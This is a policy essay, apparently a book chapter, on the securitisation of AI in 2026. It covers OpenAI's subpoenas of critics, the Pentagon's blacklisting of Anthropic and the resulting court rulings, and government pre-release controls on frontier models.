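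OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was secretly funding its critics. It had some reason to ask Encode, which had filed a brief on Musk's side of the case. But Encode said it took no money from Musk. Messages about a state bill also had little to do with the restructuring. Joshua Achiam, who then led OpenAI's work on its mission, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so.

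The subpoenas didn't stop SB 53, which Newsom signed about six weeks after the deputy's visit. They may have had more effect on smaller groups. Tyler Johnston, who runs a watchdog called the Midas Project, said insurers became unwilling to cover his organisation because of the dispute. A group that can't get insurance may have to stop criticising OpenAI even if OpenAI never wins a ruling against it.

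## How much bargaining power remains when AI is a permanent national security matter?

OpenAI's subpoenas made it more expensive for small nonprofits to criticise the company. A government can put far more pressure on an AI company, as the US government did to Anthropic in 2026 after the company refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose. The dispute was part of the securitisation of AI, in which officials come to treat the technology as a national security matter, cite a rival state as the reason, and rely on secrecy and emergency powers.

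### An emergency with no end date

The Manhattan Project scientists could lobby openly once the war was over, but AI campaigners can't count on their emergency ending. Officials fear that criminals and hostile states will misuse powerful models and that China will build better ones, and each new model renews both fears. An insider who waits for the crisis to pass before speaking out may therefore stay quiet for a whole career, and a temporary exception to a safety rule may never expire.

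Secrecy makes promises harder to check. When soldiers use a model on a classified network, the public and the company that made it may not learn what they did with it. Emergency powers let officials act before hearing objections, and a company may lose its customers in the meantime. Officials can also answer almost any proposed limit by saying China would not accept it. Outsiders can test the models Chinese companies publish but not any secret ones, so they cannot tell how close the race is. American officials were badly wrong about Soviet missiles when only they could see the evidence.

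A long emergency helps people who want limits in one way, because officials who have had years to plan a decision find it harder to claim that it is too urgent for a hearing.

The earlier bargaining example needs one more number to cover this situation. In it, a company does the $2 billion of safety tests it promised because skipping them would bring a 30% chance of a $10 billion loss, or $3 billion on average, from a campaign. Now suppose the government wants the model immediately, and the company sees a 25% chance that officials will cost it $8 billion in business if it insists on testing first. That is an expected penalty of $2 billion. The company keeps its promise only if

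*cost of keeping it + expected government penalty ≤ expected cost of breaking it*

Keeping the promise now costs the company $4 billion, while breaking it still has an expected cost of $3 billion, so the company skips the tests even though the campaigners are as strong as before. To offset the government's threat, the campaigners would have to raise their chance of inflicting a $10 billion loss on the company from 30% to 40%. The promise would also be just worth keeping if the company expected a judge to cancel the government's penalty half the time, because the expected penalty would then fall to $1 billion.

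A reward, such as a large contract, for breaking a promise has the same effect as a penalty for keeping it. Companies that expect this kind of pressure may also stop making clear promises.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how the dispute began. The two sides agree on most of the facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting to get clearance for top-secret work. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

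Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude for analysing foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations, among other things. They ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could pick a target and launch a strike by itself. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare.

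It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to decide whom to kill. It also argued that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible. For example, American agencies can legally buy some kinds of personal data, and a promise to obey the law would not stop them from using a model to combine that data into detailed records of millions of people's lives.

In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" wording into its AI contracts. He met Dario Amodei on 24 February, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to make it supply Claude without its restrictions on use. The threats conflicted,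 because the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal decision on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March Emil Michael, the undersecretary who had led the negotiations, emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

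The lost contract was a small part of the penalty. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business and hurt its reputation ahead of its public offering, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The company survived and went public in November, but a smaller one might have had to give in.

Anthropic also could not enforce the two limits it was defending, because they were only contract terms and it could not see how the military used Claude or stop a use it objected to. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the response to an executive's question about Claude's role in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Press reports said that Anthropic had raised concerns about that role with Palantir, a military contractor. Amodei told the Pentagon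 that Anthropic had no objection to the use, but Michael still cited the executive's question as a reason to doubt that Claude would keep working in an operation. Yet a company can't check a promise about secret uses without asking such questions.

### What the other companies accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. xAI had already agreed to let the military use its models for any lawful purpose on classified networks. OpenAI announced an agreement within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. OpenAI also accepted "all lawful purposes", but its contract referred to existing laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and OpenAI kept control of its safety software.

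In a memo to staff that soon leaked, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". Many of OpenAI's users and some of its employees were also unhappy. Within days OpenAI added a clause against intentionally using its models for domestic surveillance of Americans. Anthropic's refusal and the public reaction seem to have won a concession from OpenAI, which had not refused. It is hard to say how much the clause protects Americans, because the word "intentionally" is open to interpretation and outsiders can't monitor a classified network.

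Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, supported Anthropic in court, as did retired military officers, 149 former judges, trade associations and a group of Catholic theologians. Of the outside briefs listed in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), fifteen supported Anthropic and one supported the government. But OpenAI and Google kept supplying the Pentagon, and, as with Project Maven, the military could move its work to other suppliers. About 90% of its classified AI work had left Anthropic by early September, according to Constantin (2026) in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the rest would soon follow.

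### Two laws, two rulings

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company had to challenge the designations in different courts (Anthropic, 2026). The laws differ by only a few words, but the courts' rulings depended on those words.

| | 2010 law (section 3252) | 2018 law (section 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
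| Where a company can sue | An ordinary federal court | Only the D.C. Circuit, an appeals court in Washington |
| Result by December 2026 | Struck down in August | Upheld 2–1 in September; Anthropic wants a rehearing |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions on 26 March and issued a final ruling against most of them on 27 August. In the final ruling, she found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair hearing. The evidence for the supposed risk was a four-page memo. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could access models the military was already running, and admitted that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands.

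Lin also cited the government's threat to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, and its continued negotiations after it had declared the company a threat. In April the National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly began using Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding security flaws. Officials would have been unlikely to do this if they feared sabotage. Lin struck down the designation under the 2010 law, Trump's ban across the government and Hegseth's order to contractors, but made clear that the Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

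The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start. In April it refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the military's needs during an active conflict, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September two of the three judges on the panel upheld that designation.

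Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic's motives didn't matter, because the 2018 law covers only what a company does. Anthropic had no off switch for Claude, but it trained its values and limits into each new version, and the Pentagon would need new versions. The majority also found that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because it campaigned for AI regulation.

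Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside nearby words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and concluded that the law was about deception, whereas Anthropic had stated its limits openly. She warned that the company that replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between agreeing to the secretary's demands and becoming a national security threat.

Henderson has the better argument about what the label is for. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But other companies' models are black boxes too, and replacing Claude with a model whose maker asks fewer questions doesn't make the Pentagon safer. The majority's stronger argument rests on the phrase "any person", which is plainly broader than "an adversary". Frazier (2026),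 in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading, when Congress's own words point to a narrower kind of threat.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even where nobody had shown a bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018. Until it does, Anthropic's refusal has left other companies in a weaker legal position, because a court has upheld this penalty.

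The penalty also affects business that the law doesn't restrict. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, government lawyers told Lin that the 2010 law let contractors keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, and even to write software for the Pentagon. That restriction was much narrower than Hegseth's ban on any business at all. Yet after the September ruling, Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* suggested that contractors consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely. A cautious contractor may do so because switching to another model is easier than arguing with the Pentagon.

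### Requests that companies don't refuse

While the case was in court, the White House was setting up a way to examine new models before their release. On 2 June 2026 Trump issued Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under the order, the director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models", and their developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before release. According to Breaking Defense (2026), selected private companies, or "trusted partners", would also get early access.

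The arrangement is voluntary, and GovCIO reports that officials cannot use it to create a licensing system. But the tests that help decide which models it covers are secret. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists a classified benchmarking process and the access framework among the tasks due by 1 August. According to Leicht's *Locked Down*, an essay on how governments take control of powerful technologies, the administration then declined to publish the framework.

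Leicht describes three occasions in 2026 when the government held back a model even though no law required government approval. Officials stopped Anthropic from letting more organisations use Mythos through Project Glasswing, the company's programme for finding and fixing security flaws. They told OpenAI to wait when it was about to release its 5.6 series of models. When the administration felt left out of a decision about Anthropic's Fable 5, it imposed sweeping export controls that took the model off the market.

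Export controls require a licence to supply a technology abroad, and sometimes to supply it to foreigners within the country. A company that sells access over the internet may have to cut off nearly everyone while it works out which customers need a licence. The government accepted Fable 5's release only after long negotiations, during which Anthropic had to demonstrate the filters that stop the model from answering dangerous requests.

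| Measure | Can the government enforce it? |
|---|---|
| Early access under Order 14409 | No |
| A request to delay a release | Not by itself, but officials can threaten other measures |
| Export controls | Yes, with fines and prison sentences |
| Exclusion under the 2018 law | Yes, for the Pentagon's systems and contractors' work on them |
| Defense Production Act | Yes for ordinary supplies; no court has decided whether it can force a company to change a model's limits |
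| Cybersecurity directives under Order 14409 | Yes, but they bind civilian agencies and not AI companies |

Companies comply with unenforceable requests partly because they fear enforceable measures. Leicht thinks no sane developer will simply release a frontier model again after Fable 5. But he also says the companies are increasingly alarmed by their own products, so they may sometimes agree with officials. A campaigner can't tell whether fear or agreement mattered more in delaying a release.

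Some researchers call this soft nationalisation, meaning that a government gains control over a company's important decisions without buying it. Leicht describes the government and the companies as dependent on each other. The government needs the companies for its military lead and for the stock market, and the companies need its goodwill to build data centres and stay competitive. This leaves the companies with some bargaining power, but the public has much less because the two sides negotiate in private.

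### Can anyone spread the power out?

Leicht calls his view "optimistic fatalism". He expects securitisation to continue because the risks are real and no government will let private companies control a technology that could rival its own power. Frontier AI depends on large data centres, scarce chips and enormous investment, which are much easier to control than encryption code was in the days of the Clipper chip. A government could also use the best models to watch for people building others.

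Leicht thinks people outside government can still affect who holds the power. He wants civilian agencies such as CAISI to share the work with intelligence agencies, Congress to pass a law soon, and independent evaluators to become better than the NSA at testing models. Officials would then find it harder to argue that only a secret agency has the necessary skill. He says many officials don't want the job anyway and would be glad if somebody competent took it.

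The events of 2026 mostly support his prediction that officials will overreach, retreat after protests, and keep part of what they took. David Sacks campaigned against an early version of Order 14409 and got the review period shortened, but the order still gave the NSA a central role. Lin's ruling fits less well, because she struck down Trump's ban on Anthropic across the whole government and left no smaller version in place.

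It is harder to say whether evaluators can stay independent, because most of the information they need will belong to companies or the government. If they need security clearances, officials can revoke those, as they revoked Oppenheimer's. METR and Redwood Research could examine the Hugging Face break-in because OpenAI gave them access and nobody had classified the evidence. Evaluators would be more secure with a legal right of access, which is one reason Leicht wants a law passed soon. He warns that laws written during a crisis, such as the Patriot Act after the September 2001 attacks, tend to give the executive more power.

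### Do security arguments weaken safeguards?

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues that countries remove AI safeguards because they fear falling behind, and that this makes all of them less safe. In Abiri's view, any lead is too short to bring the security they want. By Abiri's figures, the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. Abiri also argues that weaker rules make it easier for enemies to misuse the models and more likely that somebody builds one that nobody can control.

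Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, made a related argument about the military in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025). Engineers who build nuclear plants or weapons must show that dangerous failures are rarer than an agreed limit. Khlaaf and West argued that AI companies and some AI safety groups had replaced such limits with vaguer ideas of safety, and had used talk of an arms race to justify putting unreliable models into military systems. They called this "safety revisionism".

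Khlaaf and West's criticism applies to Anthropic as well as to the Pentagon. Anthropic sought military customers and has argued for years that democracies must stay ahead in AI. It then had trouble objecting when officials used the same argument to demand fewer limits. On autonomous weapons, however, Anthropic argued that Claude fails too often for the task, which is the kind of argument Khlaaf and West want.

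In 2026, security arguments sometimes strengthened safeguards. Officials worried about hackers made Anthropic prove that Fable 5 would refuse dangerous requests, and they slowed releases that the companies wanted to make sooner. They also tried to remove the limits on their own use of Claude. Security officials seem to favour safeguards that restrict other people and to resist those that restrict them. Treating AI as a national security matter may therefore reduce harm for someone who mainly fears misuse by criminals, but it is much worse for someone who fears concentration of power.

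Intelligence agencies don't want a model they can't control, but they may accept more risk from an unreliable one if they believe China is about to overtake them.

### Who should decide how the military uses AI?

The government argues that voters chose the president, not Amodei. The D.C. Circuit's majority agreed that the president and the secretary must balance the technology's risks (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Thayer (2026) makes the case well in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. Thayer argues that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but if it supplies something the military depends on and keeps control over lawful uses, commanders can't be certain what will work.

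Michael said in a sworn statement that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. Needing such a call is a serious practical problem because no officer could rely on it in a battle. Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier.

The argument justifies ending the contract, but not damaging Anthropic's business with everyone else, which is what Trump and Hegseth set out to do. Voters also elect Congress, which wrote the laws that limit what a secretary can do to a supplier. If Henderson is right about the 2018 law, Hegseth ignored the wishes of elected officials.

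The argument also depends on voters knowing how the military uses AI, because they can't hold a president responsible for a surveillance programme they have never heard of. A dispute with a supplier is one of the few ways the public learns that there is a decision to make, although Amodei isn't a good substitute for an informed public.

### Where leverage is left

Courts helped Anthropic more than protest could have. They forced officials to produce their evidence, and the government dropped or narrowed some of its claims before it lost in San Francisco. But Anthropic had to wait six months for two conflicting final rulings, and appeals could take years. A company with less money might settle long before then. Donors and civil liberties groups could reduce that risk by paying its legal costs.

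Congress has a more direct option because the Pentagon asked for all *lawful* uses. If it made a kind of surveillance illegal, the limit would apply to every supplier's models, and no company would have to refuse an order. Congress could also replace "any person" in the 2018 law with "an adversary", which would protect companies that state their limits openly. Campaigners who want either change can use the government's argument that elected officials should decide. Secrecy would still make violations of a surveillance ban hard to detect, so the ban would need inspectors or protected whistleblowers.

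A supplier's leverage depends on how easily the government can replace it. The NSA reportedly used Mythos despite Trump's ban because it needed Mythos's capabilities. The Pentagon had less reason to compromise over Claude once other companies offered to take over the work. If OpenAI, Google and xAI had each insisted on the same two limits as Anthropic, Hegseth would have had no comparable supplier. A formal agreement among competitors to do this might break antitrust law, but each company could decide to do it independently, and its employees could press for that.

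People inside the Pentagon have some influence too. The department and its cloud suppliers already test each new version of Claude before approving it for use. An official who added a maximum failure rate to those tests would be following Khlaaf and West's recommendation, and could describe it as protecting soldiers.

Allied governments can affect the companies but not the American military. Europe's AI Act excludes defence, as Constantin notes, though its rules for general-purpose models apply to American companies that sell there. Britain's AI Security Institute can warn its own government about the models it tests. Both the rules and the testing depend on access to American models, which Washington could restrict with export controls. However, the United States needs its allies, because the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that produce the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures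 most of those chips. Their governments could ask for a role in testing American models in return for helping to keep the chips from China. But they rely on the United States for their defence, so they are unlikely to push very hard.
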